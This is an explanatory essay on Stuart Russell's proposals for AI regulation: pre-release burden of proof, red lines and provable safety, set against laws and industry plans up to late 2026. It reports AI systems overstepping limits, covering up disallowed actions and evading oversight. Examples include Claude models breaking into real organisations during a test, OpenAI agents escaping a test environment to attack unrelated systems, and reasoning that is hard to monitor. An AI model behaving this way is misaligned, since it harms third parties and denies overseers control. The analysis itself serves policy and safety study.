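# Stuart Russell's proposals for AI regulation: burden of proof, red lines and provable safety

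## Russell's diagnosis and the rules he asked for

Stuart Russell, a British-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2023 that governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) as they regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines. Developers would carry the burden of proof and would have to show a regulator that a system is safe before releasing it. Since nobody can yet fully define "safe" for AI, they would at minimum have to show that the system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, which Russell calls red lines. In the long run, he wants researchers to build AI so that developers can prove such claims.

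Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 and is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He has been an AI researcher for more than forty years, and much of his criticism of his own field is that it set itself the wrong goal.

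### Objectives that nobody can read

AI researchers borrowed their idea of intelligence from economics and philosophy: a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, such as checkmate or a destination, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the "standard model". His written testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), describes its main flaw, which is that a machine pursuing a badly stated objective can produce results people didn't want. He names the flaw after King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family.

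That matters more as machines become more capable. The designers of a robot that can only move around a laboratory can foresee most of the trouble it might cause. A more capable system in the open world has many more ways to reach its objective, some of which involve preventing human interference, acquiring resources or deceiving people. Russell's everyday example is social media algorithms trained to maximise clicks. He thinks they learn to change their users, because a user with more extreme tastes is easier to predict. He supports this with theory and simulations, but complains that the platforms have not allowed the large experiments that would test it. Elsewhere in the same testimony he states the manipulation as fact, which goes beyond that evidence.

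Russell considers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a worse case. A language model estimates how likely any sequence of words is, so it can predict the next word of a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps until its predictions fit the training text. No one writes in an objective like "persuade the reader", but the people who wrote the training text had objectives of their own, such as selling something, winning an election or finding a spouse. Russell expects a model that imitates their writing to pick up their goals as well, as "modes" that a turn in the conversation can switch on, much as a multilingual model picks up separate languages.

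Russell's example is "Sydney", the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine. In early 2023 it produced pages of text declaring love for the journalist Kevin Roose and urging him to leave his wife, while Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes. One strange conversation and an analogy with languages are weak evidence that language models have goals. But Russell's policy depends only on nobody being able to look inside a model and rule such goals out, which was the case in 2023.

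### Making AI safe and making safe AI

Russell had a low opinion of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the remedy companies used for bad behaviour by their models. In RLHF, people rank a model's possible answers, the system learns a measure of quality from the rankings, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Russell told the senators that without this step, ChatGPT would be prone to advise people on suicide and to help with bioweapons. RLHF makes such answers rarer but does not eliminate them.

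Russell uses "making AI safe" to describe building a system first and then reducing whatever bad behaviour turns up. He wants developers to "make safe AI" instead, by designing for safety from the beginning. The slogan appears in the title of a London Futurists podcast episode he recorded in late 2023, *Don't try to make AI safe*. *Safe AI* (Russell, 2023), a set of slides from a talk that May, gives some idea of the difference. In deep learning, a single trained network turns sensory input into behaviour. In the older, knowledge-based approach, a system has separate parts for what it knows, for its estimate of the current situation and for deliberating over possible futures. Engineers can examine these parts one at a time and work out from them how the whole system will behave.

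Patching and testing alone are not enough, because a test covers only the inputs it includes. To extend the result to other inputs, the developer needs some reason to think the system will behave similarly there, and in most engineering that reason comes from knowing how the system works. Russell gives two cases in which good performance was misleading. An attacker can make image recognition systems that score well on ordinary photographs put a picture in any category by altering a few pixels too slightly for a person to see. And Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who used an odd but legal style of play. Russell's own group helped find this weakness, which had not shown up in the programs' record of wins.

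A low rate of bad answers in testing supports a claim about typical use, but not a claim that a system will never help anyone make a weapon, especially when the person asking chooses the words. Comparing these fixes to reactors, Russell told the Senate that "they leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". This exaggerates the harm done by the chatbots of 2023, but his argument about what a developer can know doesn't depend on how much harm they did.

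However, the two approaches are less distinct than the slogan implies. Later in the same testimony, Russell includes RLHF in a list of research on AI that is "safe by design". He regards it as a special case of his favoured approach, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from them. So he objects to using RLHF as a patch on a network that nobody understands.

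### The testimony of July 2023

Russell gave this testimony on 25 July 2023 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Before proposing anything, he admitted that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He also admitted that there was no accepted template for a safe system, comparable to the standard reactor designs that regulators have. He then set out, under five headings, what governments could do in the meantime.

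- Urgent rules for present harms. Governments should license providers and register systems, and researchers should have access to systems that could manipulate large numbers of people. The law needs precise definitions of fairness, and standards for labelling machine-made content. People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. Russell also reported that many AI researchers want a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill, and pointed out that it would matter outside the military too, for instance for an armed door camera.
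- Basic safety requirements. Every system should have to meet these before deployment, and the provider of one that breaks them should have to withdraw it at once. They include a termination obligation, a duty to build in a working way of shutting down a system and all its copies, and to use it when set conditions occur.
- A new agency. Russell doubted that legislation alone could keep up. The European Union had just had to add a whole section on language models to its draft AI Act, because nobody had them in mind when the drafting began.
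- International coordination. Every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, so he thought agreement possible, as it had been on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- Safety research. Foundations and private individuals were paying for most of it. Russell wanted far more public money, and perhaps an international body comparable to CERN, the particle physics organisation.

Burden of proof, red lines and provable safety all come under the second and fifth headings, and each makes up for something the others lack. The burden of proof determines who must show that a system is safe, but a duty to prove "safety" is empty while nobody can define the word. Red lines supply something definite to prove. Russell says they are necessary but not sufficient conditions, so a system could stay within all of them and still do harm. Provable safety concerns how a developer could meet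 the duty, and by Russell's diagnosis nobody could do so for a large language model.

Russell accepted that these rules could keep some systems off the market. If a provider cannot show that its system meets the criteria, he wrote, "so be it". In 2023 he told the senators that systems which defame real people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market", shortly after describing how ChatGPT had invented accusations against an American law professor and an Australian mayor. By that standard, ChatGPT, then the best-known AI product in the world, would have had to be withdrawn. He also expected the rules to have the useful effect of making companies pay for research on making AI predictable and controllable.

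### From the Senate to the scrapped Astra

Earlier in 2023, Russell had backed a call for a six-month halt in AI development to let regulation catch up, according to the World Economic Forum's *Understanding AI Development*. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December, referred readers to his July testimony for most of his proposals and kept to "one basic principle", the burden of proof. The role of the red lines also changed. The July summary listed requirements "whose violation should result in removal from the market". In December, a similar list became the minimum that a developer must prove before release, with removal as the penalty if the system crosses a line anyway.

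In May 2024 Russell co-authored a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. In the University of Oxford's press release (2024), he called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". In his July 2023 testimony, he had already played down the voluntary commitments that AI companies had announced four days earlier, in which they promised only to "give significant attention" to several kinds of unacceptable behaviour.

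From late 2025, Russell spoke more in public about why companies will not fix the problem themselves. He told a newspaper that the head of one large AI company was frightened of what a machine might do but could not slow down, because rivals would overtake him (Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said he believed that the heads of all the main AI companies want to disarm but cannot do it "unilaterally", since their investors would throw them out. He blamed governments for "a total dereliction of duty" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Days later in Paris, he asked an audience to imagine that the world had set up tests for dangerous AI and that the systems had begun to fail them (The Star, *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher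 says*). In May 2026, he was Elon Musk's only expert witness on AI technology in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT (eWeek, 2026, *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*). SecurityWeek reported that he again raised the "winner take all" contest there, describing it as itself a threat to humanity.

That September OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model did badly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its instructions. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of that interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets having introduced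 the language of "alignment" in 2014 because it led people to think that the answer is a machine that knows exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. He also criticised a proposal from the leadership of Anthropic, another leading AI company, to slow development, and asked for compulsory state certification before release.

This is probably not much of a reversal for Russell, even though he backed a pause in 2023. The pause was meant to give regulators time, whereas a slowdown that companies run themselves leaves the decision with the companies. Jackson objected to the Astra decision for the same reason, arguing that OpenAI may well have chosen rightly but should not have been the one to decide.

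### What has dated and what has held

Russell's list of things that language models could not do has aged badly. In July 2023 he wrote that they could not add multi-digit numbers correctly, had difficulty with complex plans, and could not deliberate for long because each input passes through a fixed number of layers before the model produces a word. He added that their only memory was the text they had already produced. Models have since used that text to get around the limit on deliberation. If a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, each extra word gives it another pass through the network, so it can work on a problem for as long as it keeps writing. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first results that gave the company confidence in training such "reasoning models" to mid-2023, about when Russell was telling the Senate that models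 could not deliberate for long. Pachocki reports that three years later these models operate computers and carry out research projects.

Russell had hedged, warning the senators against complacency, saying that many groups were working to overcome these weaknesses, and naming planning over long periods as one of the breakthroughs still to come. He still holds the broader view. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he says that language models may be "a detour" and disagrees with Norvig, who thinks the field already has the basic template for human-level AI. Russell's policy proposals depend little on who is right. If he underrated language models, opaque systems became powerful sooner than he expected, and the case for regulating them also arose sooner.

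Russell's claim that AI systems are opaque does matter to the policy, and it has held up better. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what goes on inside neural networks, and for years its main aim was to understand them fully by breaking them down into comprehensible parts. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that its priorities had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within six to eighteen months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the need is pressing because AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what was going on inside the model when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues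 (2025), *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

It is now too strong to say, as Russell did in 2023, that "we have no way to find out" what a model's objectives are. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and the company runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence. Meanwhile, the written steps of a reasoning model, an easier source of evidence for overseers, are becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

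Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more optimistic. He argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks are too tangled to understand. In one well-known image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of them are easy to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If it holds, Russell's description of networks as "black boxes" will need revising. A regulator applying his rule would still want more evidence, because knowing what each neuron responds to does not yet show what the whole network will do on an untested input.

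## Making developers prove safety before release

A burden of proof settles what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose an AI system has passed its tests, but nobody can say how it will behave on inputs that the tests left out. A government can let the developer sell it until someone shows that it is dangerous, or keep it off the market until the developer shows that it is safe. Russell would keep it off the market. His argument, as he put it to the Senate in 2023, runs roughly as follows:

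1. Dangerous products must meet specified safety criteria before anyone sells or deploys them.
2. The provider has to show that its product meets the criteria.
3. Advanced AI is a dangerous product.
4. So providers of advanced AI have to show that it meets safety criteria, and may not release it if they cannot.

To support the opening premise, Russell lists nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches. Food safety experts had told him that far more regulations apply to sandwiches than to AI systems. Sandwiches don't really fit the list, because a café has to follow rules on hygiene and labelling but does not have to prove each new sandwich safe to an agency before selling it. Most products reach the market in much the same way. Governments demand proof in advance for only a few kinds of product, typically where one failure can kill many people or where buyers cannot judge the danger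 themselves. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI is one of them.

Some of the people who build AI now say that it is dangerous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares it to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if someone designs or operates them badly. Regulators treat these products differently, though. American carmakers certify their own models, whereas an aircraft maker has to wait for a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. Someone can therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree with Russell about whom the developer has to convince.

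### Reactors, aircraft and medicines

One of Russell's examples of a proper demonstration is the fault-tree analysis of a nuclear reactor. Engineers start from damage to the reactor core and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must all happen, and roughly add the probabilities when any one failure is enough.

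Suppose that a nuclear plant loses its normal cooling once in 100 years and has two backup pumps, each of which fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the core overheats about once in 100 million years. But a regulator can ask about floods. If one loss of cooling in 10,000 comes with a flood that disables both pumps, the core overheats about once in a million years, a hundred times as often. Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded the backup generators.

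The regulator can find the weak point because the analysis lists the parts and the engineers' assumptions about them. A developer who reports that a language model refused 9,999 out of 10,000 dangerous requests gives the regulator much less to question.

Fault trees can still be wrong. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a far higher rate than calculations suggest for modern designs, although these reactors were older. The nuclear comparison supports Russell's claim that regulators can demand a reasoned case for safety, though that case may turn out to be wrong.

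It is harder to define what a developer must prove for AI than for aircraft. Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that safety is fairly easy to define for a plane, which should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to. AI systems are so general that people can use them in countless ways, and the possible harms are just as varied.

Medicines are the closest match in one respect, since regulators approve some drugs on the evidence of trials even though nobody fully understands how they work. This is only a partial precedent for approving a well-tested but opaque language model. Regulators approve a drug at a stated dose for a stated condition, and patients do not search for a dose that makes it unsafe, whereas chatbot users do search for wording that defeats the safeguards. Trials also cannot detect very rare harms, which worry Russell most.

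### One in 100 million a year

Russell has given different figures for the risk he would tolerate. He told Whitworth in 2025 that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level would presumably be zero, which no technology could meet. By September he was again giving a figure of about one in 100 million a year, this time for losing control of superintelligent systems, according to InternetUA.

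The derivation is rough. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark for core damage, one in 10,000 per reactor-year, is much looser than the figure Russell starts from, and extinction is surely more than ten or a hundred times worse than a meltdown. But his conclusion about testing doesn't depend on the exact number.

Let *p* be the highest failure rate that the regulator will accept, per system per year. If a system fails at that rate, the chance that it gets through *n* independent system-years without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*pn*). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a system with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so *n* is about 3 divided by *p*. Russell's threshold of one in 100 million would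 therefore require about 300 million system-years without a failure, and a threshold a thousand times looser would still require about 300,000.

A company could try to accumulate 300 million years of testing by running a million copies for 300 years, or more copies for less time. However, copies of one model share their flaws, so they are not independent trials. If a model misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity to escape, testing more copies without that opportunity would not reveal the problem. Russell's figure also appears to cover the total risk to humanity. If 1,000 different systems each posed a risk of one in 100 million a year, the total would be about one in 100,000 a year.

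A structured argument can support such numbers with much less testing. Suppose an AI system attempts something catastrophic once a year and must get past four barriers, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the barriers fail independently, the system succeeds once in 100 million years, and testers can check each barrier with about 300 trials. Independence is again the weak point, because a capable system trying to get past the barriers might find one trick that defeats all four. A mathematical proof would cover every permitted input, as long as its assumptions hold. A very low threshold therefore leads Russell from testing towards structured argument, and then towards proof.

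Russell also uses the threshold less carefully. Whitworth quotes company leaders' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, including 25 per cent from Amodei and 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai, and Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". But the leaders estimated the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe, whereas Russell's threshold is a chance per year. A 10 per cent risk is about 0.2 per cent a year if spread evenly over fifty years, but fifty times that if it all falls in one year. Both rates are far above his threshold, but the ratio depends on the period chosen.

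AI companies have mostly not proposed a numerical risk limit of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored their published safety policies, and every company got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often define thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

### Licences, registers and an agency

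To apply Russell's rule, a government has to know who is building AI and what they have built. He therefore says that licensing providers and registering hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs are prerequisites. He plays down the trouble this involves by comparing it with opening a restaurant in the US, which takes about ten permits and compulsory training for every employee. Around 50,000 new restaurants still open there each year. The comparison is fair for licences and registers but not for proof of safety, because restaurants don't have to show that they will poison fewer than one customer in 100 million.

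A new agency would write the detailed rules and judge the developers' evidence. Russell worries that statutes date quickly. A commentary in Lawfare raises the same concern, because many state and federal bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology and may not cover future models. Russell also argues that an agency would bring expertise into government, and that the US will struggle to take part in international coordination if responsibility for AI is split between several bodies.

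Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024), in *When Code Isn't Law*, explain why AI would be harder for such an agency to regulate than aircraft. An expert agency normally writes a standard, engineers design to it, and inspectors compare the design with the standard. A deep learning system's behaviour emerges from training rather than direct design, so inspectors have no design to compare. Judge and colleagues would keep the expert agency but adapt it, with consolidated authority, licensing, compulsory disclosure about training data and models, formal verification of behaviour, and the ability to intervene quickly. Meanwhile, governments would contain the risks of today's opaque models and support research into AI that developers can prove is safe.

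The call for rapid intervention is an important concession. Aviation regulators can also ground aircraft, but an agency that cannot examine a design before approving it should expect to make more mistakes.

### Objections to licensing and delay

In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that licensing is neither feasible nor effective. As training gets cheaper, people who want a dangerous model will build one without permission. Licensing would also concentrate the industry in a few firms, they said, so a flaw in one widely used model would affect everybody. Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), add that proposed rules often don't match the harm that prompted them, and that regulators may lack the technical means to carry them out.

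Russell concedes part of this. He told the Senate that policing the spread of software seems "essentially impossible", and he looks instead to the few manufacturers of advanced chips, whose hardware might block unapproved programs. Later proposals try to limit concentration by sparing small developers. Amodei's June plan, for instance, would require tests only for models above a threshold of computing power. This helps start-ups but not a firm trying to catch up with the leaders.

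It is reasonable to suspect the AI leaders' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed rules for it. But the charge that regulation entrenches established firms is strongest when those firms can easily get the required licences. If Russell is right that nobody can yet prove a large language model safe, his standard would stop the established firms first.

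Another worry is that regulators don't know enough to write good rules. Amodei thinks detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that policymakers encourage companies to keep developing and revising their AI risk management, rather than impose detailed rules or wait for the practice to mature.

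Russell's rule requires the developer to produce evidence of safety, so the regulator only has to judge it. According to Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Amodei acknowledges that researchers understand just "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Under Russell's rule, that is a reason to withhold approval. But judging evidence still takes expertise. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

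People also die because of delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Approval is slow in medicine, one of Russell's models for AI. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European process, and Amodei wants regulators to move faster as AI produces more and better candidates.

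Russell answers in Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits do not need human-level general AI. He cites the specialised protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize. His argument is less convincing for programming because, according to Amodei, general-purpose models now write most of the code at major AI companies. A stronger reply is that people can recover from a late release but not from extinction. That justifies a very strict standard for loss of control, but not for defamation, to which Russell applies an equally strict standard.

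### What lawmakers have proposed

About six weeks after Russell's testimony, the senators who led the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for an AI law. Companies developing advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would need a licence from an independent body. To keep it, they would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. This would have shifted part of the burden of proof to developers, because a company without a licence could not operate. But the conditions covered companies' procedures more than the safety of particular models. Congress never enacted the framework.

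California came closer to passing a law when its legislature approved SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to build in a way to shut them down, and to assess before release whether a model could cause mass casualties or comparable disasters. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. However, they would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

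The laws that California and New York passed mainly require disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposals, says these laws require developers to publish a safety framework and evaluations of their frontier models' risks. A developer can publish unfavorable results, release the model anyway, and still comply.

President Trump opposed stricter regulation in September 2026 and called fears of catastrophe "fake", InternetUA reports. Two weeks later, he and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies do not need the auditors' approval to release their systems.

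By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three more ambitious proposals, none of which had become law. The news site Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A power to block models does not by itself shift the burden of proof to developers, because officials may first have to show that a model is dangerous.

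- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It is the closest of the three to Russell's rule, though much would depend on what officials did when the evidence was unclear.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so it gives developers nothing definite to prove.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators would improve the evidence and liability would penalise harm afterwards, but neither keeps an unproven model off the market.

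### Certifying or slowing down

Russell also signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Russell told Handelsblatt that the signatories meant to set conditions, not to demand a ban. In effect, the statement puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence. It goes beyond his Senate proposals by covering development as well as release, and by letting the public refuse a system that scientists consider safe.

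In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", mainly to gain time. AI was starting to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wanted companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

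Amodei's idea draws on the Formula 1 safety car, which slows the drivers without stopping the race. In a reply published in the Guardian and summarised by InternetUA, Russell says he thinks this is the wrong comparison, because safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slowdown provides. A new aircraft enters service once it has passed all its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He likened the alternative to Boeing releasing a new plane every year and hoping to finish the tests in time.

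Russell and Amodei agree on more than this suggests. Russell noticed that Amodei also wants models that reach a given level of capability to be certified as meeting set safety criteria, and Russell regards this as essentially his own approach. Both think that companies cannot manage this alone. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell takes statements to that effect by Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a signal to governments to step in.

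Amodei's proposals have since moved towards Russell's. The June plan invoked the FAA, which can keep an aircraft on the ground without finding it dangerous. But under the plan, the government could block a model only if it determined, with the help of outside assessors, that the risks were unacceptable. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, explains that the pacing principle would let an agency stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security, which he calls close to "a license to train".

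That is probably the closest the head of a leading AI company has come to accepting Russell's burden of proof. The speed limit works differently, because it is a waiting period that ends on schedule whatever researchers have found by then. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, Parekh reports, and Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait of its own.

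Amodei also wants to keep penalties after harm occurs. He says that complying with AI law should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees on both points.

The November principles go further in one respect than Russell's Senate proposals, which put the test before release. Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Harm can begin at that stage, since the OpenAI agents whose attacks alarmed Amodei had escaped from a test environment.

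## Behaviours that AI systems must never show

Russell names particular behaviours because he thinks "safe" is too general a word to define. In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said that its meaning depends on context and culture, and that the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is fuzzy. But an AI system that copies itself without permission, or advises terrorists on building a biological weapon, is unsafe by any reasonable definition, wherever the exact boundary lies.

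Russell also has a tactical reason for naming prohibited behaviours. He expects AI companies to spend heavily on lobbying against regulation, so he wants rules that politicians can easily defend. For example, a ban on selling software that breaks into other people's computers is hard to oppose in public.

Russell also hopes that red lines will push companies towards a different technology. In the talk he imagines an aviation industry that bred larger and larger birds instead of building aeroplanes. When the breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration to certify a bird for passengers, officials reply that in all the tests the birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. The breeders then get Congress to abolish the rules. AI companies complain that nobody could comply with a rule that requires high confidence in a system's safety, and Russell answers that they chose a technology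 that nobody can be confident about. A behaviour therefore belongs on the list of red lines both because it is harmful and because a developer could not rule it out without understanding the system.

### Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours

Russell and eight other members of an expert council set out the idea more fully in *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article from March 2025. They distinguish usage red lines, which are purposes for which people may not use an AI system, from behavioural red lines, which are actions that an AI system must never take, whatever its user asks for. In their example, an AI agent must not spy on someone through a webcam, even to fulfil a legitimate request.

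The red lines in the European Union's AI Act mostly concern how people use AI. It bans social scoring, subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and some uses of biometric data, including certain kinds of live facial recognition in public. Companies may not sell systems for these purposes either, but a general-purpose system that someone could misuse in these ways remains legal.

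Lawmakers can often address the same harm with either a usage ban or a behavioural ban. Suppose a man gets an AI agent to track his neighbours' movements. Under a usage ban, he has broken the law. Under a behavioural ban, the agent should have refused, and if he got round its refusal with a cleverly worded prompt, the developer is at fault. Russell and his co-authors expect governments to enforce usage bans mainly ex post, by punishing offenders. For behavioural bans, governments can also set ex ante rules, because inspectors can examine a system before anyone uses it.

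### Tests for a good red line

The World Economic Forum article gives three properties that a red line should ideally have:

- Clarity. The rule should define the behaviour well enough for people to measure it.
- Obvious unacceptability. A violation should do severe harm and clearly offend against what society accepts.
- Universality. The rule should apply in the same way across contexts, places and times.

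The authors add that compliance should be difficult enough to improve safety engineering. If a company could comply by adding a simple filter that blocks certain outputs, it would not need to make the underlying system more predictable.

They then give nine examples. AI systems must not replicate themselves, break into computer systems, advise on weapons of mass destruction, physically attack people, pretend to be human, defame real people, carry out unauthorised surveillance, disclose private information or discriminate. The authors say they do not advocate putting every item into law, and they admit that some fail their own tests. Countries disagree about what counts as defamation and which groups the law should protect from discrimination. Russell nevertheless included defamation in both lists he gave the Senate in 2023.

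A clear rule can also forbid too much. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell suggested a simple rule to stop algorithms from killing people: no computer may control a physical device designed to inflict physical harm. Read literally, this bans guided missiles, including those that shoot down other missiles.

"Power-seeking" poses a similar problem. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, tentatively defines it as an action that leaves an AI system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. An agent that installs useful software might qualify. The article recommends setting out what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then using cases to narrow the grey area between them.

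### Copies, break-ins and biology

AI agents now commonly start other agents to share a task. If "no self-replication" means that a system may never create a copy of itself, it forbids this. In the 2024 talk, Russell instead referred to replication "without permission", which allows the practice. That seems right when the copies run on the company's own computers and the company can stop them. But an agent that copies its model's parameters to a server its operators don't know about clearly violates the rule.

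A user might tell an agent to use whatever resources it needs, and the agent might then rent servers and install copies of itself on them. The user loosely permitted this, but a behavioural red line is meant to hold whatever the user asked for. A workable rule would probably depend on who can shut the copies down. It could forbid an agent to create any copy that the people responsible for it cannot find and stop.

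The red line against breaking into computer systems is easier to reconcile with security testing, in which companies pay experts to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. The World Economic Forum's wording covers only unauthorised access, so an AI system can do this work if the owner consents. However, the system may be wrong about whether it has that consent.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its model Claude entered the systems of three real organisations during exercises that required it to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test environment.

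The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

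All three models crossed the red line if it depends on what the owner agreed to, but at least one has a defence if it depends on what the system had reason to believe. The owner's consent is the better test for a safety rule, because the victim suffers the same harm whatever the system believed. It is also a very demanding test, since a developer would have to show that its system never mistakes a stranger's computer for a permitted target. One solution is to give the agent a list of machines whose owners have consented and block it from contacting any others, which leaves the developer with a much narrower claim to prove.

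Weapons advice is the hardest of the three because the danger of some answers depends on who receives them. These answers fall between ordinary biology teaching, such as explaining how viruses infect cells, and a complete plan for making a pandemic virus, which is plainly forbidden. Russell told the Senate about an exercise in which students at MIT spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four candidate pandemic pathogens and advised them on where people without laboratory skills could find help. An experienced virologist would have learned much less from the same answers.

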